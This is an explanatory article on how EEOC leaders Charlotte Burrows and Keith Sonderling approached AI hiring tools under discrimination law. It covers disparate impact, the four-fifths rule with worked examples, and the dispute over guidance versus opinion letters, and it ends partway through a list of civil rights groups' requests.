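# Charlotte Burrows and Keith Sonderling on how the EEOC should approach hiring AI

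## The agency, the law and the two commissioners

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces US laws against job discrimination. Congress created it through Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Many employers now use AI hiring tools, meaning software that screens, scores, ranks or interviews applicants, whether or not it uses machine learning. They often buy these tools from vendors, the companies that build them.

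Charlotte Burrows, a Democrat, chaired the EEOC from 2021 to January 2025. Keith Sonderling, a Republican, was a commissioner from 2020 to August 2024. Both spoke often about how existing discrimination law applies to hiring AI. Much of their disagreement was about which of the agency's tools to use.

### Who decides what

Under the U.S. Code, the commission has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and each serves a five-year term. Members whose terms have run out can stay for another 60 days while Congress is in session, or longer if the president has sent the Senate a nominee for the seat. Three members make a quorum. The president also picks the chair, who runs the agency's operations and hires most of its staff, and separately appoints a general counsel, who conducts its lawsuits.

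The chair has one of the commission's five votes, so a chair without a majority can do only what does not require a vote. The law firm Seyfarth's *Trump Fires EEOC Commissioners, Testing Constitutional Limits on Presidential Power* (2025) explains which actions do. The commission must vote to approve formal guidance. It must also vote before the agency can begin work on a binding rule, a regulation with the force of law that an agency normally adopts after public notice and comment. The chair alone can issue or withdraw a technical assistance document, which explains the EEOC's view of existing law but binds neither employers nor courts.

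A regulation that the EEOC (2020) adopted shortly before Burrows became chair makes the same distinction based on a document's content. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations, a document needs a majority vote if it takes a legal position for the first time or changes an existing one. If it only restates settled policy, it must circulate among the commissioners but doesn't need a vote. A chair acting alone can therefore explain the EEOC's existing legal positions but can't add to or change them, and the next chair can remove the explanation.

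Lawsuits fall on both sides of the line. Under a delegation dating from January 2021, Seyfarth explained, the general counsel could file routine cases without asking the commissioners. The commission kept the vote on cases alleging systemic discrimination, expensive cases, and cases on unsettled legal questions likely to cause public controversy. It also kept the vote on amicus briefs, which the agency files in other people's lawsuits to tell the court how it reads the law. A first case against the maker of a hiring algorithm would very likely have landed on the commissioners' desks. (In January 2026, after both Burrows and Sonderling had gone, the EEOC announced that the commission would vote on the vast majority of cases.)

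The summer of 2023 was therefore a turning point for Burrows, who until then had chaired a commission without a Democratic majority. The EEOC's main document on hiring software and Title VII, *Title VII and AI* (2023), came out before that, on May 18, with a note that it was "issued upon approval of the Chair." It needed no Republican vote, but it also lacked the standing that a vote would have given it.

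That summer the Senate confirmed Kalpana Kotagal, giving Democrats a three-to-two majority. Seyfarth (2024) listed the measures Burrows then passed over Republican objections, including guidance on workplace harassment, regulations on the treatment of pregnant workers, and the agency's strategic and enforcement plans. The measure most relevant to hiring software was an amicus brief in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a vendor. Sonderling and the other Republican, Andrea Lucas, voted against filing it.

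The commissioners split by party on policy more than on litigation. Seyfarth also noted that most EEOC litigation goes ahead with support from both parties or without a formal vote, and the EEOC's *Commission Votes December 2024* (2024) includes a unanimous vote to file a brief in a retaliation case against Ford. On policy, Seyfarth observed that Lucas had voted with the Democrats several times, while Sonderling never joined the recent Democratic majority when Lucas dissented.

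A chair also has power over the agenda. Commissioners used to be able to delay a vote by asking for a proposal to be discussed at a public meeting. In August 2020 Janet Dhillon, the Republican chair at the time, moved to change this practice. Burrows, then the only Democrat on the panel, warned that the change could make the agency less transparent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Chair's Voting Policy Change Sparks Partisan Conflict* (2020).

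In January 2025, when Democrats were about to lose the chair, they adopted written procedures that gave commissioners 30 days to review proposed guidance and regulations and 10 days to review proposed lawsuits, HR Dive reported. The procedures also let any commissioner delay a policy action until the chair had allowed a discussion of it. Republicans repealed them a year later in a 2-1 vote. Even under these rules, a commissioner in the minority could argue, delay and vote no, but could not block a measure that had three votes.

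### Two kinds of discrimination

Title VII covers two kinds of discrimination, and the difference matters for software. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. An employer who sets a screening program to reject women commits disparate treatment. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent and occurs when a neutral practice screens out a protected group and the job does not justify the practice. For example, a résumé screener might have no information about sex but mark applicants down for gaps in employment. If women in the applicant pool have more gaps, the screener will reject more of them, even if nobody at the company intended this or knew about it.

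The 1964 act did not originally spell out a claim for disparate impact. The Supreme Court read one into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), as Spiropoulos recounts in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*. Duke Power had required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for jobs outside its lowest-paid department, and these requirements shut out Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) quotes the unanimous court's description of such barriers as "built-in headwinds" and points out that they were unrelated to measuring whether someone could do the work.

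Courts spent the next two decades arguing over how much an employer had to show in its defense. Congress settled much of this dispute in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the statute and put the burden of justifying a challenged practice on the employer. The Trump administration has since turned against the doctrine, but SHRM, the human resources association, reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department's opinion against it does not change the statute and that workers can still sue.

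A disparate impact case has three steps, which HR-Guide's *EEO* lays out with the statute's wording:

1. The applicant shows, usually with statistics, that a particular practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. The employer can attack the numbers or offer its own.
2. If the disparity holds up, the employer must prove that the practice is "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
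3. If the employer proves that, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs as well and that the employer refused to adopt.

Many employers fail at the second step. Burrows gives an example from 2021 that involved no AI. A trucking company had rejected women as drivers because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to driving a truck. Many of the women had already done such work successfully. The EEOC, which had first filed the case under Trump, obtained relief for them. An employer that uses a vendor's score is in much the same position if nobody has checked what the score predicts.

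Two other statutes apply to hiring tests. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations in testing and forbids tests that screen out people with disabilities unless the tests are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, but an employer can defend a test that disadvantages older people by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Courts disagree about whether the act allows job applicants, as well as employees, to bring disparate impact claims.

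### The four-fifths rule, with numbers

The usual starting point for deciding how big a disparity must be to suggest disparate impact is the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal guidelines on how employers should check their selection procedures. Under their rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

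Take an invented case. A résumé screener reads applications from 100 men and 100 women, and passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40. Divide the lower by the higher:

0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

That is below 0.8, so the screener fails the rule of thumb. It would have needed to pass 48 women to meet it.

At this point, the ratio is a warning sign for the employer and very likely supports the first step of an applicant's case. It does not prove that anyone meant to keep women out. It doesn't prove unlawful discrimination either, because the employer has not yet had a chance to show that the screener selects people who do the job better. If the employer can show that, and nobody can identify an equally good alternative that disadvantages women less, a ratio of 0.67 is lawful.

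The ratio also doesn't account for how many people applied. If men and women had the same chance of passing, a gap this wide would come up by luck less than one time in a hundred with 100 applicants of each sex. With ten of each, six men and four women passing would still give a ratio of 0.67, but luck would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Under the guidelines, a difference based on small numbers that is not statistically significant may not count as adverse impact.

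The four-fifths rule can also miss adverse impact, which is probably the bigger worry for software, since one program can screen an enormous number of résumés. Suppose a program screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and passes 5,000 of the men and 4,500 of the women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9, well above the four-fifths threshold. But chance is not a believable explanation for the gap, and 500 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Under the guidelines, a difference too small to break the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

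An employer whose tool shows adverse impact is supposed to validate it by producing evidence that it measures something the job needs. The employer can collect data showing that scores go along with important parts of job performance, or show that the test's content is a fair sample of the work. The same study should also look for alternatives with less impact. Under a provision from 1978, evidence that supports a pass/fail cutoff may not be enough to support ranking people by score, which many AI hiring tools do.

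Under the guidelines, federal agencies will usually leave the separate stages of hiring alone if the whole process, from application to offer, has no adverse impact. An employer would still take a risk by relying on later interviews to offset lopsided results from a screening tool. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which FindLaw reproduces, a state agency used a written test that kept a disproportionate number of Black employees from being considered for promotion, then promoted enough of those who passed that Black candidates did better overall than white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final tally was no defense and that the people shut out by the test could still sue over it.

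The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, and do not apply to the age discrimination law. The EEOC may soon rescind them. It has sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Burrows and Sonderling

Burrows was an associate deputy attorney general at the Justice Department before she joined the EEOC. She became chair in January 2021 and started the agency's AI initiative that year. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he made Lucas acting chair. About a week later he dismissed Burrows and another Democrat, Jocelyn Samuels, before their terms ended. Title VII sets five-year terms but has no clause limiting the president's power to remove a commissioner, and Seyfarth called the move unprecedented at the EEOC. The dismissals left two members, one short of a quorum, and the commission could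 not vote again until the Senate confirmed Brittany Panuccio that October, Bloomberg Government reported. After a technology policy fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, Burrows is now a senior affiliated research scholar at NYU School of Law. She still writes in defense of disparate impact.

Sonderling represented employers as a labor lawyer in Florida until 2017, when he joined the Labor Department. He was deputy and then acting head of its division that enforces wage and hour law. He moved to the EEOC in 2020 and was its vice chair until January 2021. Seyfarth credits him as the first commissioner to take up AI in employment in any depth, that same year. His term expired in July 2024 and he left in August. The Senate confirmed him as deputy secretary of labor in March 2025, by 53 to 46 according to the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labor nominations. He became acting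 secretary in April 2026, when Lori Chavez-DeRemer left the post. The Senate confirmed him as secretary on September 30 by 47 to 41, as Freking (2026) reported in *Senate approves Trump's pick to lead the Labor Department*. The Labor Department is separate from the EEOC, and its secretary has no vote there.

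## What Burrows and Sonderling agreed on

Late in 2021, Burrows and Sonderling appeared a week apart on the same radio program, hosted by Tom Temin of Federal News Network. Both described a résumé screener that a technology company had tried out and that marked down applicants from women's colleges. Sonderling identified the company as Amazon. Over the next three years, both made the same four claims, which are easier to understand when applied to a single hypothetical purchase.

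A company buys a program that records video of applicants answering questions, transcribes their answers and scores the transcripts. The vendor won't explain the scoring. The program passes 50% of applicants born in the United States and 30% of applicants born in Vietnam, a ratio of 0.6.

### The law already covers software

When Burrows launched the EEOC's AI initiative on October 28, 2021, she said that the technology might be evolving, but "anti-discrimination laws still apply" (EEOC, 2021). In May 2023 she told the Associated Press that employers were not exempt if they discriminated in "some high-tech way" (Los Angeles Times, *Check your ‘bossware’ tools for bias, U.S. agency head warns employers*, 2023).

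By that October, Burrows was worried that talk of new AI laws had left people thinking they were in a "law-free zone." She said so in a public conversation at a Washington think tank, transcribed in Brookings' *AI in Employment and Hiring* (2023). Earlier that year, the EEOC had joined the Justice Department and two consumer protection agencies in a statement that they would enforce existing law. Burrows explained that one agency's statute can sometimes reach conduct that another's can't, and that employers should hear a single position from the government. The April 2024 version, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), names nine agencies, including the Labor Department. The agencies traced discrimination by automated systems to skewed data, to "black boxes" that even their developers may not understand, and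 to developers who misjudge how people will use their products.

Sonderling had taken the same position in September 2021, before the launch. In Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Bias Needs EEOC Oversight, Official Says* (2021), he said the job was to apply laws "that may be old to new technologies," and that the EEOC would look at an algorithm's results whether or not anyone had designed it to discriminate. He gave his reasoning most clearly in May 2024, at a conference held by the hiring-AI vendor Paradox. Employers make a limited number of decisions about people, such as whom to hire, promote or fire, and he said in Paradox's *Q&A with the EEOC Commissioner* (2024) that he hadn't seen an AI tool introduce a new kind of decision. Burrows, arguing from the applicant's side, said at Brookings that the law can apply to any step that keeps someone from getting the job if they fail it,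 even an algorithm that decides who sees the job ad.

The video scorer is such a step, so the law treats its 50% and 30% as it would treat the same pass rates from a panel of human interviewers. Calculating those rates doesn't require examining the program. Sonderling emphasized this in State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with Keith Sonderling* (2024), where he was interviewed by a vice president of Workday, the defendant in *Mobley*. He said EEOC investigators can't read code and don't need to. The employer's task is harder later, when it must prove that the score relates to the job. Even then, it could check whether high scorers turn out to be better workers, without knowing how the program produced the scores.

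Disability law is stricter in one respect because, as Burrows pointed out, one wrongly excluded person is enough for a claim, without statistics about a group. An applicant whose stammer garbles the transcript could have a claim even if the program passes most people with disabilities.

They differed a little on whether existing law was enough. Burrows, speaking for herself, said that new powers might be needed and would be welcome. Sonderling told Eightfold AI, another vendor of hiring AI, in the interview *Deregulating AI in HR* that debate about changing the law distracted from the laws employers already had to follow.

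### The employer answers for the tool

At the launch event, Burrows warned that employers "can't just take a vendor's word" that a product is lawful, according to Nextgov's *EEOC Launches Initiative to Ensure AI Doesn’t Exacerbate Civil Rights Issues*. She wanted employers to ask questions and test the claims. When the EEOC published its Title VII document in May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that employers would in many cases be responsible even if a vendor ran the tool.

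Sonderling was blunter. The law has no defense that "the robot made the decision," he said in a 2022 interview with a consulting firm, Deloitte's *AI Ignition*. He explained why in 2024, in Rocket-Hire's *EEOC Commissioner Keith Sonderling’s Take on Ethics & Regulation*, an interview with a consultancy that works on hiring tests. The EEOC has jurisdiction over employers, unions and staffing agencies. Congress drew up that list in the 1960s, and software vendors aren't on it. The European Union's AI Act, he noted, makes vendors liable too. (Whether a US vendor can count as something on the list is what the parties dispute in *Mobley*.)

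This message suited the vendors who often hosted Sonderling, but he doesn't seem to have tailored it to them, since he told the Washington Examiner the same thing in August 2024 (*Employee civil rights protections at risk under AI DEI hiring discrimination*).

So the company with the video scorer gains nothing by saying that it couldn't see inside the program or that the vendor has the recordings. Applicants often take these tests on a vendor's website and the vendor keeps the data, but Sonderling told Rocket-Hire that the employer would have to produce that data and would be liable regardless.

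In the same interview, Sonderling imagined investigators visiting two companies. One can show why it chose its vendor, what skills it asked the tool to assess and how it tested the results. The other can say only that the vendor promised diversity and better hiring. He thought the first would obviously be better off. He is probably right, though good intentions don't excuse a disparate impact. The records help mainly because they may show that the tool measures something the job requires.

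### Less bias, or much more of it

Burrows and Sonderling both thought software could make hiring fairer. In her launch statement, Burrows said AI had "great potential to improve our lives," including at work, but warned that it could also hide and prolong bias. Sonderling said for years, in nearly the same words, that a tool can reduce discrimination if it is carefully designed and properly used, but can otherwise discriminate on a larger scale than any individual could. He made this argument at length in a 2022 law review article.

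Sonderling's optimism about hiring AI started with the information it can keep out of a hiring decision. On the radio in 2021, he described a manager who notices that an applicant is pregnant or disabled, starts thinking about the cost of leave or accommodations, and can't ignore it. A program that works only from a transcript doesn't have that information. Software can also remove names from résumés, since a name has no bearing on ability and may reveal sex, religion or national origin. He told Deloitte that he also liked tools that edit job ads. An ad for a "coding ninja" may put women off, and a comparison with successful employees may show that the job doesn't need a degree.

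Burrows and Sonderling also described the same two ways hiring AI can go wrong. One starts with the training data. If a company's staff are mostly alike and it uses a program to find more people like them, the program will select similar people. Besides the Amazon screener, both cited a tool that had identified being named Jared and having played lacrosse as signs of a good employee.

Both also warned that employers could use software to discriminate deliberately. Sonderling told Rocket-Hire that a manager who wanted to reject women once had to search paper résumés for female names, but software can now do it to the whole pool in a few clicks. At Brookings, Burrows described an employer whose online form automatically turned away women over 55 and men over 60. She said automation was "magnifying what an individual might do one by one." Sonderling added in the Washington Examiner that using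 such a filter to bring people into the pool because of their race or sex is just as unlawful.

Sonderling himself raised an example very close to the video scorer. After praising transcripts to Deloitte for hiding the applicant's face, he asked what happens to someone with a heavy accent. If the software captures 99% of a native speaker's words and 50% of the other applicant's, the native speaker can give worse answers and still score higher, so transcription would replace one source of bias with another.

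Scale makes the second problem worse, because the scorer mistranscribes Vietnamese-born applicants at every branch of the company, while a prejudiced interviewer harms only the people he or she interviews. The fault may also be easier to fix, since one repair would correct it at every branch. But the company can't pass extra applicants because they were born in Vietnam. It has to improve the transcription or stop using the program, and if a better transcription service exists, a rejected applicant could offer it as the less discriminatory alternative.

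### Teaching employers first

In September 2021 Sonderling told Bloomberg Law that it would be unfair for the government or private lawyers to pursue users of hiring AI while the responsible agency "has said nothing." About eight weeks later, Burrows launched an initiative that was to include meetings with interested groups, examples of good practice and technical assistance. She told the Brookings audience that most people want to comply, and that preventing discrimination helps workers far more than seeking relief for them afterward. Sonderling also believed that no employer wanted to harm its own workers. He told Deloitte that he focused on the "prevent" part of the EEOC's mission to prevent and remedy discrimination.

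Burrows and Sonderling both repeatedly pointed out that EEOC investigations usually begin with a complaint and that rejected applicants seldom know software was involved. Burrows had the agency's investigators learn to ask about signs of it, such as a rejection that arrives at two in the morning, five minutes after the application.

In the example, a rejected applicant knows that she recorded answers. She probably doesn't know that a program scored them, and she has no way to learn how other Vietnamese-born applicants did. The company could check those applicants' results in an afternoon if it has the data and somebody tells it to.

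Burrows saw the EEOC as a translator between civil rights lawyers and software developers, who each knew a great deal but rarely talked to one another. She advised employers to tell their vendors what disability law requires, and to make sure that applicants who can't use the automated process can reach a person.

Both also wanted people to check the software's decisions. Sonderling warned Deloitte's listeners against a "set it and forget it" approach. Burrows said more about why checking might fail. Give recruiters a numbered list of 20 applicants, she said, and they will look at the first five, even if someone has told them that all 20 are equally qualified. People tend to believe the software, and reviewers who just confirm its rejections protect nobody. Reviewers therefore need training, and they need to know that the company will back them if they overrule it.

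Burrows and Sonderling disagreed about whom the EEOC should learn from. At the agency's public hearing on hiring AI on January 31, 2023, Sonderling criticized the witness list in his opening statement. He said that two of the 12 witnesses represented employer organizations and that none had ever built, sold, bought or had to implement a hiring AI tool, according to a transcript of the EEOC's *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023). His complaint was fair as a description of that hearing but less fair as a description of Burrows's whole approach, since she had told Temin in 2021 that she would consult vendors and the people who design the tools.

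### Tone or belief?

Burrows's best-known lines are warnings. When she launched the initiative, she said that AI must not become a "high-tech pathway to discrimination." *Burrows Warns Of 'Snake Oil' As EEOC Tackles Bias In AI* (Ottaway, 2021) reported her remark about "snake oil salespeople" the same day. TechTarget's fuller account, *EEOC worries about 'snake oil' products in AI recruiting*, includes what she said next, that there were "a lot of good products out there, too."

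Sonderling sounded much warmer about hiring AI than Burrows. "I want this technology to flourish," he told Eightfold, and he told the Paradox conference that he was a fan. Those were vendors' events, where speakers usually praise the technology. His statement at the 2023 hearing is better evidence of what he thought. He said there that the vendors he had met were taking discrimination seriously.

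Much of the difference between them is tone. Sonderling could be as critical of vendors' sales claims as Burrows was. At State of the Net, he said that employers who rushed to install hiring software on a promise of no bias would be in "significant trouble." Both believed that the outcome depends on how the software is designed and used, but they seem to have leaned different ways on how many of the products on sale are well designed and well used.

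When Temin asked Burrows for success stories, she called removing human bias the "holy grail." She declined to name a product and said she didn't know for certain that the goal "has been fully realized." Her evidence of failure was mostly the Amazon and Jared stories. They show how a tool can go wrong but not how often, and Temin remarked that the horror stories are well known because they are horror stories.

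As evidence of discrimination by people, Sonderling pointed to research in which Black and Asian American applicants did better after deleting references to race from their résumés. He was speaking in May 2024 at *Adopting AI in the Workplace*, an event at the think tank CSIS. He also cited the $1.2 billion that the EEOC had collected from employers in two years and 80,000 new cases in one year, MeriTalk reported. TechTarget's *Ex-EEOC commissioner* supported his view with an experiment using 84,000 fictitious résumés, in which white-sounding names drew more callbacks than Black-sounding ones.

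The résumé research is good evidence that human hiring is biased. The EEOC's totals are weaker evidence because they count complaints rather than findings and also cover matters such as harassment and retaliation. None of the résumé research tests whether software does better, and much of it supports hiding applicants' names, which an employer can do without buying AI.

Hiding the obvious details may not be enough. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, testified at the 2023 hearing that a model with no information about race or sex can still discriminate through other facts that stand in for them. Sonderling knew this, and told Deloitte that software could mask sports teams and graduation dates too. It's harder to see how a video scorer could mask an accent, since it has to process the applicant's speech.

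My reading of the record would be too neat if it made one of them an optimist and the other a pessimist.

Sonderling compared the tools with biased managers, and Burrows compared them with what vendors promised. Both could be right about the same product, because the video scorer might treat Vietnamese-born applicants better than the old interviewers did and still fall well short of what its vendor promised. Either way, the company would have to justify the gap in results between those applicants and others.

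They did disagree about whether software makes discrimination easier to detect. Burrows told the Brookings audience that the main challenge was opacity. Sonderling asked TechTarget, "what about the black box of the human brain?" He argued that a manager's motives are hidden too, whereas a well-designed system records the factors behind each decision. He is partly right about the video scorer. An investigator could compare pass rates and replay the answers the software transcribed incorrectly, which nobody can do with an interviewer's memory. But a stored score doesn't show why the program gave it, and the records are useful only if the vendor keeps them and the employer can obtain them.

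## Guidance, opinion letters and binding rules

The company that scores video interviews with software wants to know, before anyone sues, whether it can keep using the program. How firm an answer the EEOC can give depends on the statute involved and whether the commissioners vote.

### What the EEOC can make binding

Title VII gives the EEOC little power to write rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations; conformity of regulations with administrative procedure provisions*, it may issue "suitable procedural regulations," which cover matters such as how a worker files a complaint. It can't adopt a binding rule that a pass-rate ratio of 0.6 is unlawful, or that employers must test every AI hiring tool once a year. The EEOC (2016) explained that it may also publish regulations interpreting Title VII. These interpretive regulations create no new rights or duties, and courts follow them only as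 far as they find them persuasive.

Other statutes do let the EEOC make binding rules on substance. According to the same bulletin, these include the Americans with Disabilities Act, the age discrimination law and the law against genetic discrimination. Burrows or Sonderling could therefore have proposed, for example, a rule requiring employers to tell applicants what an automated test measures, so that someone with a stammer could ask for another format. The rule would not have helped the Vietnamese-born applicants, because their claim falls under Title VII.

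Burrows and Sonderling, who called his own approach deregulatory, disagreed about what kind of advice the EEOC should give on hiring AI. Neither appears ever to have asked for a binding AI rule under Title VII, and the agency had no authority to issue a substantive one.

### Burrows's two documents

The initiative that Burrows launched in October 2021 had five parts, none of them a regulation. The EEOC planned to hold meetings, provide examples of good practice, offer technical assistance, set up an internal working group and research how companies design and use hiring technology. The agency had already held a public meeting on big data in hiring in 2016.

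The first technical assistance document, on disability, came out on May 12, 2022. In it, the EEOC warned employers about tools that claim to measure personality, speech patterns or other traits with no necessary connection to the job. Using such a tool may be illegal if it screens out a disabled person who could do the essential parts of the work, with an accommodation if needed. That description comes from *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* (2024), a letter to Burrows from the American Civil Liberties Union and five other groups. A short tip sheet for workers accompanied the EEOC document.

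The second document, issued on May 18, 2023, dealt with disparate impact under Title VII and explained to employers how the four-fifths rule applies to software. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* described it as endorsing the rule, which is a little too strong. The document called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb and warned that a tool could satisfy it and still be unlawful.

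Both documents told employers that they were responsible for tools they bought as well as tools they built. The 2023 document added that a vendor may be the employer's agent if the employer has authorized it to act on the employer's behalf. This advice was useful to the company with the video scorer, but the company would not have learned from it how often to retest the program or what evidence would justify the scores.

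The commission didn't vote on either document, and the EEOC didn't put either out for public comment. Burrows's critics and allies agree on this. In *The Sound and Fury of Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (December 2025), Kelley and Rogers complained that the chair alone had issued all of the agency's AI guidance under Biden. The ACLU urged her in its letter to turn the advice into official guidance approved by a commission vote.

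Burrows's procedure was lawful, because the EEOC's 2020 regulation on guidance requires public comment only for "significant" guidance, and technical assistance needs no vote. But when she had a Democratic majority, from the summer of 2023, she did not use it to pass guidance on hiring AI.

### The deregulatory approach

Sonderling set out his alternative in *The Promise and The Peril* (2022), a law review article he wrote with Bradford Kelley, his chief counsel, and Lance Casimir. They called it "deregulatory", an odd word since there were no federal rules on hiring AI to repeal. They meant that the government should rely on existing discrimination law, which they argued would keep innovation going. Their argument rests on three premises, which Eightfold AI summarized when it interviewed Sonderling.

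The first premise is that existing law is enough. Burrows agreed that existing law applies to software, which is a weaker claim. No one can compare pass rates without knowing that software was involved. The ACLU pointed out that current law doesn't explicitly require employers to disclose their use of these tools, and Sonderling himself often said that rejected applicants seldom know about it. Whether existing law is enough therefore depends on whether the EEOC can find bad tools without applicants' help.

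The second premise is that government agencies don't know enough about AI to regulate it well. This is consistent with Sonderling's remark that EEOC investigators needn't read code, because comparing pass rates takes no technical knowledge, while telling companies how to design or test a model takes a good deal. Kelley and Rogers start from the same lack of expertise and conclude that the agencies should have invited public comment, because people who build the technology could have taught them something. The agencies' lack of expertise is a stronger reason to consult widely before writing a rule than it is never to write one.

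The third premise, that new rules would slow innovation, has the weakest support. The best evidence for it concerns badly drafted state laws. Drawing on the 2022 article, Kelley and Rogers criticize an Illinois law that requires employers to notify applicants before AI analyzes their video interviews. The law doesn't define AI, set a penalty or specify whether an employer may reject an applicant who refuses the analysis. These gaps would reasonably frustrate a company that uses AI to score interviews, but a clearer law would fix them.

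But their other main example, New York City's hiring-AI law, has probably not held back much innovation. They cite a Cornell study that found most employers had opted out of complying.

The 2022 article offered employers best practices instead of new rules, and Sonderling encouraged companies to audit themselves. Sonderling and Kelley (2023), in *Filling the Void*, went further and argued that the private sector should lead the national discussion of responsible AI. They had in mind company principles, checklists and templates, along with standards from universities and civil rights groups, and wanted all these groups to work with the government.

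Sonderling still supported guidance. In 2021 he had complained that the EEOC was silent on hiring AI. Later he asked Rocket-Hire's host to share a federal document on AI and disability discrimination with listeners before their interview. He also wanted advice that an employer could safely rely on.

### Advice that protects the employer

An opinion letter is an agency's written answer to a question about how the law applies to stated facts. Sonderling and Kelley (2022), in *The Sword and the Shield*, argued that agencies should issue many more of them. Most of the article is about wage law, where the Labor Department has used such letters since the 1940s. It issued 318 letters between 2003 and 2009, then switched under Obama to general statements about whole industries or types of worker, and published seven of those. Sonderling and Kelley preferred the letters because they dealt with an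 employer's actual practices. They also valued letters as a way to apply a 1930s law to a modern economy. The same reasoning would apply to using the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to judge software that scores video interviews.

Someone requesting an opinion letter sends the EEOC a statement of the facts and the legal question, and the commission may choose not to respond. If it does respond, the commissioners vote on the letter. According to the EEOC's *Formal Opinion Letters*, an employer that relied on the letter in good faith and did what it allowed may have a defense to liability under Title VII. The statute preserves that defense even if the commission later withdraws the letter or a court decides that it was wrong.

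So the company could describe its scorer, report the 50% and 30% pass rates, enclose its evidence that the scores predict job performance and ask whether it may continue. If a majority said yes, the Vietnamese-born applicants would probably lose any Title VII case over the program as the company had described it. The applicant with the stammer could still sue, because the disability law has no such defense. Asking would also be risky, because the company would be giving evidence of a disparity to the agency that enforces the law.

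Victoria Lipnic, a Republican former acting chair of the EEOC, said Burrows was "not a big fan" of opinion letters, HR Dive reported. Burrows had warned that publishing one of the agency's letters in 2020 would create "a cottage industry" of parties wanting the EEOC to weigh in on their disputes. Other critics called the letters get-out-of-jail-free cards.

Sonderling and Kelley replied that these objections were wrong. They wrote that an opinion letter clarifies the law without changing it, and that clarifying the law can't encourage anyone to break it. They also considered letters an efficient use of an agency's time.

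Their reply on the first point overlooks that the defense matters only when the letter turns out to be wrong, since an employer that follows a correct letter hasn't broken the law. When the letter is wrong, the rejected applicants bear the consequences of the agency's mistake. That may be acceptable in exchange for certainty on a settled question, such as how to count a truck driver's rest time. It looks worse for an AI hiring tool, whose vendor may change the model a month after the vote. The facts in the letter would then no longer describe the program, and the employer might need to ask again, which is roughly what Burrows feared.

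Any employer could read Burrows's own documents, by contrast, but they probably didn't protect employers who followed them, because the Title VII defense requires an interpretation "of the Commission" and only the chair had approved them.

### What employers' advocates objected to

Kelley and Rogers give the fullest account of the employers' complaints, but neither is neutral. Kelley co-wrote all three of Sonderling's articles and now works at the law firm Littler Mendelson. Rogers was the EEOC's acting general counsel and now heads the Wage and Hour Division of the Labor Department, which Sonderling leads.

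They argue that the agencies' AI documents did little more than confirm the obvious point that existing law covers AI, and that employers could not learn from them which uses were allowed. They also say this vague advice discouraged legitimate uses of AI, including some that would have reduced discrimination.

The charge of vagueness is largely fair. The chilling effect is harder to believe, at least without examples, because a document that told employers only what they already knew shouldn't have frightened many of them. Some lawyers also reassured employers. For example, Kelley Drye's *EEOC Guidance Tackles AI and Other Advanced Technologies in Employment Decision Making* told clients they could use such tools "confidently" if they had proper controls.

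The document was vague partly because it was issued without a vote and so could only restate the EEOC's existing positions. The criticism is strongest on this point, because Burrows could have asked for a vote once she had a majority. Kelley and Rogers also thought that Burrows had made a nonpartisan subject look partisan by acting alone.

Kelley and Rogers also object that the EEOC's legal counsel, while responsible for drafting the agency's guidance, sat on an advisory committee at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that was lobbying the agency on AI. They call this a serious conflict-of-interest concern. They don't identify a passage in either document that the nonprofit influenced, but the agency would have been wiser to avoid the overlap if it wanted employers to trust its advice.

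The January 2023 hearing is their other example. Like Sonderling, they object that no vendor testified, and they add that the EEOC never held another hearing on the subject. Their claim that the agency largely excluded employers' representatives goes too far. The US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, had a witness there, and *Testimony of Gary D. Friedman* came from a law firm partner who said he represented employers and had handled scores of their cases before the EEOC.

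Not all the witnesses were lawyers. In *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, Venkatasubramanian (2023), a computer scientist, reviewed what sellers of video interview scoring promise, including an end to biased judgment. He said that hype had obscured documented problems with such tools in real workplaces. The panel had no vendor to respond to him, and there was good reason to invite one.

Their sharpest point is that the EEOC has taken conflicting positions on vendor liability. It argued in court that a vendor could be liable for discrimination by its software, but in slides for a March 2024 training session, it told employers that they would be "on the hook, not the vendor." An employer negotiating a contract with a vendor would want to know which position was correct.

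### What the civil rights groups asked for

The ACLU's letter of January 25, 2024 was friendlier, but it made some of the same complaints. The groups called the two documents an important first step and then said that they were limited in scope and needed more detail. The other signers were the Center for Democracy & Technology, Governing for Impact, the National Women's Law Center, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, and Upturn. They asked Burrows for four things in 2024:

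- Fact sheets telling workers when they can request an accommodation, when they have a right to know about the software and when they can ask an employer to justify it.
- Formal guidance or rules on AI hiring tools, covering notice to applicants, risky training data, how often to retest and how to judge less discriminatory alternatives.
- Guidance on software that monitors and manages employees.
- Guidance on when vendors and online job platforms are themselves liable.

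Six more requests were for the years up to 2028:

- Technical studies of the tools employers use, which Title VII already authorizes.
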